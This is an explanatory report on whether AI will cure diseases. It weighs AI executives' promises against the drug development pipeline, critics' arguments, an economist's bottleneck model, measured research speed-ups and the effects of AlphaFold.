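# Will AI cure diseases and improve ordinary lives? The proposed pathways, the evidence and the charge of marketing

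## What is promised, and how a medicine reaches a patient

The heads of the leading AI companies say artificial intelligence will cure cancer, and perhaps all disease, within a decade or two. They expect it to speed up biological research and drug design. Many doctors and drug developers think the timetable is impossible, and some critics see the promise as advertising.

Over the weekend of 15 and 16 August 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He was replying on X to the accusation that his warnings had turned the public against AI. He attributed the public's hostility to a much older distrust of companies and governments. In the post, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer was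 by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he added. He also mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and vowed to avoid empty promises in the meantime, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. According to the AI news site Transformer, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by then. The label loosely describes a medicine whose target or molecule researchers found largely with AI.

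### What the executives have said

The most detailed version of the promise came nearly two years before that post, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, October 2024). Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That period would begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. On his fastest schedule, the results would arrive between 2031 and 2036. He argued that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology and that more intelligence would multiply them.

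In the essay, Amodei thought it possible to reduce both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers remaining. He expected Alzheimer's to become preventable, but warned that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He listed heart disease and diabetes under "improved treatment". He also guessed that most mental illness can probably be cured and that the human lifespan might double to 150 years. He added that he had no rigorous method for making these predictions and that they would almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

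In November 2026, Amodei made a shorter and bolder version of the promise to investors. In a 42-minute video for Anthropic's upcoming public share sale, he said AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports a milder claim, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. Either way, ten years from November 2026 is a different deadline from ten years after powerful AI arrives, unless Amodei believes that it has arrived or is about to. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, was among those who called the timeline impossible.

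Demis Hassabis has made the broadest and vaguest promise. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In an April 2025 television interview, he said the end of disease was within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. VentureBeat quoted a more cautious sentence from the same interview: "one day maybe we can cure all disease". By January 2026 his timeline had become "10 to 20 years", and he spoke of solving disease instead of curing it. He told Garfinkle (2026), in *The pioneer behind Google Gemini is tackling an even bigger challenge*, that he says "solve" on purpose, because nobody can promise that people will never fall ill again. He means a repeatable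 process for designing treatments as they are needed. That is a much weaker commitment, since a world with such a process could still have plenty of cancer. In August 2026 he used "cure" again, writing of helping "finally cure diseases like cancer" in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, in which he and Pichai told Google's staff about his new role.

Hassabis has also made a narrower claim that is easier to check. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he hoped that within the next couple of years drug discovery would take months instead of years. Discovery comes before testing in people.

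Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, linked a cure for cancer to computing power, measured by the electricity it uses. "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," wrote Altman (2025) in a blog post of 23 September, or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. He argued that without enough computing power the world would have to choose between the two, so "let's go build". The post gives no date for a cure and doesn't explain how the computing would produce one. Altman also wrote in it that more computing power is "the literal key to increasing revenue". Ten gigawatts was also the size of a data-centre partnership between OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia, in which Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion. Some coverage left out the "maybe", including The Independent's headline *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer*.

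### Three claims that get mixed together

People who argue about "AI will cure cancer" are often arguing about different claims, and the truth of one doesn't settle the others. The first is that AI can bring cures sooner, the second is that ordinary people will be better off as a result, and the third is that companies make the promise in order to sell.

Curing diseases and improving ordinary lives are separate promises, and either could be met without the other. If AI designed a cure for pancreatic cancer next year and the manufacturer charged two million dollars for it, most patients would be no better off. Ordinary people would gain, however, if AI helped understaffed clinics read scans correctly, even if it never contributed a new cure. Amodei's essay deals fairly briefly with who gains. He thinks that medicines, once developed, generally do get used, though he says the complete eradication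 of infectious disease depends on poverty and inequality.

Altman's motive is also a separate question from whether he is right. His sentences about cancer and revenue are a few paragraphs apart in the same post, and it is fair to read the post as a pitch for data centres. That reading doesn't settle whether ten gigawatts would be enough to find a cure, since an executive could be right or wrong about that with or without something to sell.

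Motive matters to the science when the only evidence is an executive's word, as with Amodei's claim of early glimmers. Anyone can judge a published trial result without asking who profits from it, but here a listener has little to go on except the speaker's record and interests.

### From a disease mechanism to a patient

Whether AI can bring cures sooner depends on which of the steps needed to get a new medicine to a patient are slow. Work on a medicine for bowel cancer might begin when researchers compare tumours with healthy tissue and notice that a mutated protein in the tumour cells keeps sending a signal to divide. This is a possible mechanism of the disease, and the protein becomes the target, the molecule the medicine should act on. To test the idea, researchers switch off the protein's gene in cells grown in a dish and see whether the cells stop dividing. The test is needed because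 a protein can appear in every tumour and still be only a by-product of the disease, in which case blocking it won't help patients.

Next they need a compound that blocks the protein. They develop an assay, a laboratory test that shows whether a compound affects the protein, and machines run it on millions of compounds. The few that work are called "hits". A molecule that binds to a target is a ligand, and most ligands never become medicines. Binding in a test tube doesn't show whether the molecule can survive the stomach and liver, whether enough of it will reach the tumour, or how many other proteins it will bind to. Chemists therefore spend years altering a hit, and fixing one fault often creates another. Miles Congreve, the chief scientific officer of Isomorphic, has helped bring three cancer drugs to market. When he spoke to Garfinkle, he compared the work to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole.

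Researchers then run further tests on the surviving candidate in cells and animals to look for poisonous effects and work out a safe starting dose. The predictive validity of these tests is how well their results forecast what will happen in people. The forecast can be badly wrong, partly because a tumour in a dish has no liver or immune system around it. In the United States, the company then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, for permission to begin tests in people.

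Phase I tests mainly safety and dose, typically in a few dozen people. Phase II looks for the first signs of benefit. Phase III randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the medicine or a comparison, which is the existing treatment or a placebo. Every trial needs an endpoint, the outcome researchers measure to judge whether the medicine works. For the bowel cancer drug this might be survival. Survival takes years to observe, so companies often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour shrinkage, which may or may not mean that patients live longer. If Phase III succeeds, the regulator reviews the evidence and may approve the medicine for sale. Before a patient outside the trials can take it, a doctor still has to prescribe it, and an insurer, a health service or the patient has to pay.

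The times and costs below come from Garfinkle. The last column shows how developers and AI executives expect AI to help at each stage.

| Stage | Usual time | Usual cost | Help expected from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming a target | 3 months to 3 years | about $1 million | Searching genetic data and published research for likely targets |
| Screening for hits | 12 to 18 months | about $3 million | Predicting protein shapes, proposing molecules, discarding poor ones early |
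| Turning a hit into a lead | 12 to 18 months | about $3 million | Predicting how tightly and how selectively a molecule binds |
| Improving the lead | 2 to 4 years | $5 million to $10 million | Predicting stability, absorption and side effects |
| Cell and animal tests | 1 to 3 years | $10 million to $20 million | Simulated cells and better laboratory models |
| Phases I to III | up to 10 years | $1 billion to $2 billion | Choosing doses, recruiting patients, analysing data |

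The last column includes both present practice and hopes. The FDA has received more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016, according to 凤凰网's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of AI in medicine. Those components include dose prediction and factory quality control, so the figure is not a count of medicines that AI invented. Hassabis expects it will take about ten years to build a simulated cell that could predict a drug's effect.

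Amodei and Hassabis also focus on different stages, while Altman has not named one. Isomorphic works mostly on the stages from screening to the improved lead. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that directs nearly all the laboratory work and invents new research tools, and he argues that medicines with very large effects would pass through trials faster.

On these figures, everything before the first human dose costs between $22 million and $37 million, a few percent of what the trials cost. These early stages take five years or more. In the 2025 television interview, Hassabis said that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut this to months or weeks. Ten years and billions of dollars is roughly what the whole process takes, including trials, and design accounts for perhaps half of that time and very little of the money.

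The usual estimate for the whole path, from discovery to approval, is 10 to 15 years. If a medicine needed six years to reach its first volunteer and eight more to win approval, using AI to cut the first six years to six months would reduce the total from fourteen years to eight and a half. This would be a large gain, and the trials would then be the bottleneck. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, a partner of Isomorphic, told Garfinkle she thought AI might halve the total to about five years, mostly through faster discovery. She could not see it falling much further because the safety tests and the human biology would remain.

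The failure rate matters at least as much as speed. About nine in ten candidates that enter Phase I never win approval, according to a review of clinical failures that 凤凰网 summarises. Between 40% and 50% of the failures happen because the medicine does not work well enough in patients, and about 30% because it is too toxic. AI that designs more selective molecules could plausibly reduce the toxic failures. It would do less to prevent failures in which the medicine acts on its target as intended but the target was the wrong one. If AI merely sends more candidates of the same quality into Phase I, about nine in ten of them will still fail, and somebody will have to pay for all their trials.

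### What counts as a cure

Doctors use the word "cure" strictly. According to 凤凰网, the US National Cancer Institute reserves it for cases in which all traces of the cancer have gone and the cancer will never return. Remission means only that the signs of cancer have shrunk or, in complete remission, disappeared, and they may come back. Many doctors hesitate to call a patient cured even after years of complete remission, because they cannot know that the cancer will never return. A treatment need not achieve either cure or remission. Amodei himself points out that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life.

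Amodei's 95% describes a population, so it doesn't measure how many individual patients are cured in this sense. Better prevention could greatly reduce cancer deaths without curing anyone who already has advanced disease, and so could a pill that patients took for life to keep their tumours in check.

Cancer is also many diseases. The National Cancer Institute counts more than 100 types and Transformer more than 200, depending on how finely they are divided. Sickle cell anaemia comes from a single molecular fault, which gives researchers one clear thing to fix, whereas two patients with the same cancer diagnosis may carry quite different mutations. Even a single tumour contains several populations of cells. A drug kills the sensitive ones, the resistant ones multiply, and the cancer that returns differs from the one the drug was designed to treat. A biopsy samples one spot at one moment and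 can miss the cells that matter. Once researchers sort patients by subtype, mutation and previous treatment, a group may have only a handful of people, too few to train an AI model well or to fill a trial.

Doctors can already largely cure some leukaemias with CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's own immune cells, but nobody calls that the cure for cancer. Later successes will probably also come one type of cancer at a time. Only Amodei's promise of 95% could eventually be confirmed or refuted by national cancer statistics. Altman's promise has no date, and Hassabis would first have to say what would count as AI failing to solve a disease.

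## Theory and models: how far more intelligence could speed up biology

Amodei's forecast of 95% fewer cancer deaths rests on an argument about what makes biology slow. He borrows the economists' idea that hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. Similarly, he suggests, extra intelligence helps a great deal with some tasks and not at all with others. He uses the term "returns to intelligence" for how much faster or better a task gets done with more or better thinking. For example, more intelligence may help a lot in deciding which bacteria to grow, but it doesn't shorten the overnight wait while they grow.

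Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. He thinks these discoveries come from skill and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. Most don't depend on each other, so many teams can pursue them at once. Powerful AI would supply millions of gifted researchers, which he expects would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

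Amodei accepts that intelligence has limits, and names five. Processes in cells, animals and patients take time, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, ethics and habits rule out some shortcuts, and physics rules out others. In biology, Amodei expects slow experiments, poor data and complexity to matter most, and regulation to matter once trials begin. He thinks most of these limits loosen over time because a good enough scientist may find ways around them, such as learning from cells in a dish what would otherwise take slower experiments on mice.

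### Whether skill produces the big discoveries

Besides CAR-T, Amodei's examples include CRISPR (a tool that edits chosen genes in living cells), advanced microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He gives no count to support "more than half", but the claim is plausible because a cheaper sequencer speeds up every laboratory that uses one, while a new fact about one protein mostly helps the people who study that protein.

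He gives several reasons for crediting these discoveries to skill rather than luck or money. The same few researchers often made more than one of them. The successful projects were often small, or afterthoughts that nobody expected much of. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

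This is weaker evidence than it looks. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a bigger laboratory, better students and more grants, which would help with another even if the first was lucky. The 25 years also included necessary work. Biologists noticed the odd repeated DNA in the 1980s, but they needed experiments to find out that bacteria use it as an immune system, which they didn't show until 2007. An AI that had read everything published by 1990 would have needed those experiments too. It might have proposed them a decade earlier, which would be a big gain, though well short of 25 years.

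The mRNA vaccines fit the argument less well. Amodei says they came late partly because other scientists would not support the work. Somebody already had the idea, so more intelligence would have helped only if it had improved decisions about which research to fund.

Javorsky (2026), in *AI vs Cancer*, builds a whole case on obstacles like this one. She is a physician who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence. She argues that poor data, bad incentives and the complexity of the disease hold back cancer research more than any shortage of intelligence does. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she pointed out that the world has already run something like Amodei's experiment. By some estimates medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days. There are more trained scientists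 than laboratory benches for them to work at. Yet the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed roughly flat. (Drug researchers call the related fall in approvals per research dollar Eroom's law.)

Her history is good evidence against the idea that more scientists of the usual kind will mean more cures. It does less damage to Amodei's view that a tiny number of exceptional people make the discoveries that matter, since twice as many medical papers doesn't mean twice as much insight. But his argument then depends on millions of copies of an AI that resembles those exceptional people. The shortage of laboratory space is harder for him to answer. If trained scientists can't get space today, a million virtual ones won't get it either until somebody builds more.

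Javorsky also compares spending on advanced AI and its infrastructure, which she puts at more than $540 billion in 2026, with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion a year, and says venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. The comparison suggests that the laboratories and trials virtual biologists would need are not growing nearly as fast as the computing. It doesn't prove that AI is taking money away from cancer research, because investors who lost interest in data centres wouldn't necessarily fund that research instead.

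She thinks AI can realistically help with drug development, clinical trials and medical bureaucracy, according to the notes for *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about her essay. In the interview she praised programs that read mammograms or predict whether a compound will be poisonous. Specialists train such programs on large collections of past cases with known answers. She disputes the idea that one enormous general model will find a cure by learning from everything already written.

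### Keys for the wrong locks

Daphne Koller, who has worked on machine learning for nearly three decades, runs insitro, a drug company that depends on AI. She expects AI to transform human health eventually. But in *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, the opening essay of insitro's newsletter, *Deep Phenotype*, she argues that most of the visible progress so far has come at the wrong stage.

In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) reports that Koller divides the work into three stages. Disease-to-mechanism means finding out which biological fault drives an illness, mechanism-to-drug means making a molecule that corrects the fault, and drug-to-patient means finding the people the drug helps and proving that it helps them. AI has advanced furthest at making the molecule, but the result may be what Koller describes as a key for the wrong lock. In the bowel cancer example, a model might now design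 a molecule that binds very well to a protein that turns out to be only a by-product.

Drug companies concentrate on a small number of targets. In 2024 they had about 13,600 distinct pairings of a drug with a target in development, and a quarter of them involved just 37 targets, according to figures from the consultancy L.E.K. in Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. That is roughly 90 drugs for each of those 37. Between 2015 and 2024 the number of active drug programmes nearly doubled, from about 11,000 to about 21,000, but the number of new targets entering development each year fell from around 100 before the pandemic to 30 in 2024.

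Ignorance of biology explains part of this crowding. Commercial caution probably explains much of the rest, since a target that has already yielded a successful drug is less risky than one that has yielded none. If AI makes molecules cheaper to design, more companies can easily pursue the same targets. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, an AI practitioner who writes as liangchang says AI could make the crowding worse before it makes drug development better.

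Koller has a commercial interest here, because insitro's business is understanding disease mechanisms, but her evidence doesn't depend on her word. A 2024 analysis that Deep Phenotype cites found that drugs succeed in trials about 2.6 times as often when human genetics supports their target, meaning that people born with a variant of the target's gene have a different risk of the disease. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, also treats the search for targets as the constraint. Greka thinks the way past it is to predict, with AI's help, how human cells respond to disturbances.

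Amodei replies that his virtual biologist would order new experiments and invent new ways of measuring. He complains that people keep picturing AI as a tool for analysing existing data, which would indeed give bad results if the data were bad. Alzheimer's, he writes, is exactly the type of problem that better measurement could solve. Koller also thinks biology lacks measurements, particularly of how human cells behave when researchers interfere with them, but the two disagree about how quickly biology could get them.

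One way to learn what a gene does is to turn it down in a living cell and watch what changes. Humans have about 19,400 genes that code for proteins, and one atlas distinguishes 475 types of human cell. Testing every gene once in every type would take about nine million experiments, and Deep Phenotype estimates that existing data fall short of that by a factor of about a thousand. Varying the dose or the stage of the disease would require more experiments, and testing genes in pairs would take thousands of times more.

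That estimate may be too gloomy. The drug company Xaira released a collection in 2025 that covered all the protein-coding genes in two kinds of cell, and another in 2026 that included 16 kinds. If the newer collection also covers every gene in each kind, covering 16 of the 475 kinds leaves a gap of about thirtyfold for single genes. But these are cell lines and stem cells, which can behave differently from the cells of a sick person. It also isn't necessary to fill in the whole grid. "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines," Koller writes, and she proposes building models of the regions that matter for a disease.

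Brain disease is harder because researchers can't freely take samples from living brains, and animals are a poor substitute. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes that occur in people, and adding further features of the disease raises this to about 42%. A virtual biologist that ran ten times as many experiments on these mice would still miss the changes they don't reproduce.

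Inventing a better measurement may also be the easy part, and more intelligence would help much less with proving that it works and getting it accepted. Suppose an AI designed a blood test to detect Alzheimer's 15 years before symptoms. Researchers would have to check its results against who later developed dementia. If they had no blood stored years ago from people whose outcomes they now know, they would have to wait. Shaywitz, who worked on such early indicators at Merck nearly two decades ago, recalls how much validation his colleagues wanted before they would stop a project because of one. Persuading a regulator to accept one as the endpoint of a trial was far harder. Companies also have little profit to gain from this work, since a proven test helps competitors as much as the company that paid to prove it.

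### Why mathematics moved first

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are an example of very high returns to intelligence. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

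Brilliant people had worked on these problems for decades, so a shortage of intelligence really was holding back progress. The results are evidence that AI can do original scientific thinking, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast medicine can move, because mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is written. Software can test every step of a formal proof, and a model can discard a thousand bad attempts before a person sees any. Mistakes that get through also tend to come out quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

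Now suppose the same model proposes that blocking a certain protein will slow Alzheimer's. The idea may be as clever as the proof, but to learn whether it is true, researchers have to make a drug, show that it is safe, give it to patients and follow them for years. If the drug doesn't work, they have one result, which may not show whether the target, the dose or the choice of patients was to blame. Koller contrasts this with programming, in which a compiler reports many errors at once. Shaywitz concludes that AI makes quick progress where feedback is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Predicting protein shapes, as AlphaFold does, was such a case because decades of experiments had supplied the right answers, and proteins fold by much the same rules in every species.

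Javorsky goes further, arguing that mathematics and physics have known rules that an AI can reason from, whereas biology has none. She says that covering the earth in computer chips would not be enough to simulate one minute of a human body. She may well be right about the simulation, but medicine has never needed one. Doctors cured infections with penicillin without simulating a patient, and scientists discovered CRISPR without a complete theory of the cell. The problem is that biologists have no quick way to find out which of their plausible ideas are wrong.

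### An economist's model of the bottleneck

Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess by someone who knows biology well. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, tried to work out what would have to be true for such a guess to be right. Jones took up Amodei's phrase about returns to intelligence and wrote a model to calculate them.

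In the model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. The result depends on how many tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how badly a slow task holds up the others. Jones calls this last quantity θ (theta). He assumes that θ is below zero, which means that speed at one task can't fully make up for slowness at another, as it would if θ were 1.

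Jones's main example sets θ at −1. Progress then behaves like the speed of a journey with several legs, in which a faster train doesn't shorten the walk to the station. He also assumes, roughly in line with official statistics, that a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and everything else except people's pay. If all of that equipment became infinitely good, research would take a third less time, making it 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then spend the money it saved on its human tasks, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5. Research would then be 2.25 times as fast, which is the most that better equipment could achieve. If AI could replace only half of the equipment, because the other half was microscopes and buildings, the limit would be 1.44.

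Larger gains require AI to take over work that people now do. Let *h* be the share of today's human tasks that still needs humans. With infinitely capable machines doing everything else, the greatest possible speed-up in Jones's example is

1 ÷ (⅔ × *h*)²

which gives the following limits.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
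| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold, the same speed-up Amodei predicts. To reach that bar, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' work, however intelligent it was. A very good machine that could do 80% of the work would therefore reach it, while a genius that could do only a third would not. In pure mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking, Jones expects that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously. The mathematical results of 2026, which came a year after his paper, fit this expectation well. In drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work, he thinks progress may speed up only modestly.

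How reliable these numbers are depends mostly on θ. Jones takes −1 from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific fields and found θ below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the typical one. But that study looked at teams of people with different abilities, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. If θ were −½, the formula would use a cube instead of a square, and AI would need to take over only about 30% of human tasks to reach a tenfold speed-up.

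As further evidence that bottlenecks are strong, Jones notes that researchers already have tools that vastly outperform people at important tasks. His computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime, yet economists have not come to understand the economy thousands of times faster. This is a good argument against expecting dramatic progress from a machine that does one thing well, but it is weaker against a virtual biologist that would do nearly everything, which is why the share of tasks AI can do matters so much.

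The model also doesn't account for how long experiments take. It measures progress per dollar, so a cheap experiment that takes ten years counts the same as an equally cheap one that takes ten minutes. Much of medical research consists of waiting, so Jones's limits may be too generous.

Extending lifespan is harder still, because somebody whom AI saved from cancer could still die of a stroke or dementia. Jones notes that to lengthen life greatly, medicine has to beat most of the diseases that kill people, so progress depends heavily on the slowest field of research. This is a bigger problem for Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan than for his promises about particular diseases. Jones also thinks that speed-ups of 1.2 or 1.5 times, far below his bar, would have enormous effects if they lasted for decades.

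### Measured speed-ups

Jones does not estimate how much of the work AI can do. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (August 2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues divided a biomedical research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and collected reports of how much faster AI had made each kind of work. They concluded that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast, and that future AI working at expert level with little or no supervision might speed up physical tasks up to 25 times and cognitive tasks up to 100 times. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the factor of two is probably out of date.

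Some of the reports behind the higher figures compare a machine's time on one isolated task with somebody's statement of how long people take. An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, a job that human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. Another system finished a type of genetic analysis in about five minutes, while two specialist facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for it. Reported gains for whole stages of drug discovery are much smaller. Industry estimates give a gain of 1.3 to 2 times for the work up to the start of animal and safety testing.

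One protein engineering project shows how practical delays can limit the gain from AI. AI chose and tested the proteins, and the project took six months instead of the usual six to twelve, so it was at best twice as fast. The researchers thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and uninterrupted running to one or two weeks. The six months included shipping delays, which a more intelligent AI would not have shortened, although a laboratory that did all the work on one site might have avoided them.

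Hebenstreit and colleagues also put their scenarios to eight senior biomedical researchers. The researchers found it plausible that AI would greatly speed up writing, reviewing and publishing papers, but doubted that it would do the same for designing and running experiments. All eight named the time scientists need to absorb new tools as a critical bottleneck. The panel was small, and it was judging a technology that did not yet exist. Still, its doubts concern the tasks that matter most, since faster publishing does not cure disease by itself.

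These results can't yet be put into Jones's formula to get a reliable speed-up, because nobody has measured how much each task counts in a given field. Only one of the nine tasks, running the experiments, is physical. If AI took over the other eight and all nine counted equally, the formula would give a speed-up of more than 180 times. That is implausible, because running the experiments takes far more than a ninth of the effort. Until someone measures how much each task counts, researchers can use Jones's model to work out what Amodei's forecast requires, but not whether biology meets the requirement.

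The study also considered only the research methods that biologists use today. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility of AI replacing animal experiments with simulations. So their estimates don't test Amodei's greatest hope, that AI will produce the next CRISPR.

### One cure sooner, or more cures each year

Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to reach patients: three years of desk work (reading, designing, analysing and writing), three in the laboratory and six of testing in people. If AI did all the desk work instantly, the medicine would still take nine years. With the highest speedups from Hebenstreit and colleagues, 100 times for desk work and 25 times for laboratory work, those stages would take 11 days and about six weeks. The total would be a little over six years, nearly all of it testing in people. Deep Phenotype forecasts a smaller saving from AI, 11% to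 17% of the 108 months between choosing a candidate and launching it, because doctors still have to observe patients over the course of treatment.

Those calculations are about delay, the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects finished each year, can rise a great deal even if delay stays the same. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist working by hand would need about half a day for each, so they count this as a fortyfold speed-up. The system handled 16 samples at once. If it ran day and night at full capacity, each experiment took about four and a half hours, roughly half a working day. Almost all of the gain therefore came from running experiments in parallel and overnight.

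The same thing could happen with cures. If researchers start 20 projects every January, each takes 12 years and one in ten succeeds, they produce two cures a year. Suppose powerful AI then removes the three years of desk work, so that new projects take nine years, and generates enough good ideas for researchers to start 200 a year. Once these projects began to finish, they would produce 20 cures a year. That is the tenfold increase Amodei predicts, even though each project is only a quarter shorter.

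The long wait for results limits the gain. The 200 projects started in the first January give 20 cures when they finish at the end of the ninth year, and those started the next January give 20 more at the end of the tenth. Someone who falls ill in the third year therefore sees no difference at the time. The older projects still supply two cures a year, so the decade yields 60 cures, compared with 20 without AI. That is 30 years' worth at the old rate, which is a large gain but well short of the 200 cures in a century's worth.

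Running more projects in parallel also requires more laboratories, more money and, above all, more patients for the extra trials. In this example, researchers have 240 projects under way at any time before AI arrives, and eventually 1,800. Choosing better targets would be much cheaper. If two projects in ten succeeded instead of one, the number of cures would double without any extra trials. Shaywitz and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion when they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development. Better odds in trials, especially around Phase II, made the most difference.

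Amodei's reasoning about the upper limit closely follows the distinction between delay and throughput. He stops short of predicting a hundredfold speedup because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and because animals and new equipment take time however clever the scientist is. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would require running an immense number of projects in parallel. But he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which would require almost everything to work on the first attempt.

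To get a century of cures into a decade, Amodei also has to assume that the delay becomes short. In the example above, if each new project took two years instead of nine, the decade would yield 200 cures, exactly a century's worth. He expects something like this for medicines that work extremely well. He allows about a year for such a drug from start to finish and assumes that researchers will need a few tries. Three one-year tries would fit easily into his five to ten years, but three six-year tries in a row would take 18.

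## Laboratory experiments: protein structures, designed molecules and AI research agents

AI has already greatly sped up one slow step in biology, working out the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the predicted shapes of about 365,000 proteins, when working out a single one by experiment could take months or years. Biologists have now had five years to use these predictions, so their experience is a good check on Jones's argument that speeding up one task achieves little while others stay slow.

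### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and what will bind to it. Researchers can find the order of the amino acids cheaply because DNA encodes it, but finding the shape is expensive. They have to fire X-rays at crystals of the protein, or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost of one structure at $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have solved about 130,000 distinct structures, fewer than one for every thousand known proteins.

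AlphaFold takes the order of a protein's amino acids and predicts where each one sits in the folded protein. Even a small chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, too many to try one by one. AlphaFold gets most of its clues from evolution, by comparing versions of the protein from many species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, where a change in one has to fit a change in the other. Enough of these clues rule out nearly all the shapes. AlphaFold also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, and the scores match its real accuracy well.

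Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before they can publish it, held a large stock of clean examples in one format. Every answer had the same form, a set of positions in space. There was also an agreed test, a competition held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and the judges regard a score of 90 as matching experimental accuracy. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its second version averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

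Cancer researchers have no such archive or competition. As Transformer points out, they also can't specify in advance what form a cure would take, because it might be a pill or a living cell.

### What biologists did with the predictions

The economists Hill and Stein found that the number of new experimental protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. Biologists used its predictions to help with their experiments rather than replace them. X-ray data are easier to interpret with a rough model of the protein's shape, which used to require a similar protein whose structure was already known. By the end of the period Hill and Stein studied, biologists started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the proteins without a similar known structure, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, NBER's summary of their paper.

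Hill and Stein also measured AlphaFold's effect on research into what proteins do. They used a database of about 570,000 important proteins, only 8% of which already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about that 8%, but it gave them the first predicted structures for most of the others. Basic research on the proteins with newly available structures rose by 15% to 40% relative to the rest. Comparing the two groups over the same years removes the effect of general trends, such as growth in research budgets, but not of a shift towards less familiar proteins that would have happened anyway. However, papers on the proteins with newly available structures were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that it caused at least part of the rise.

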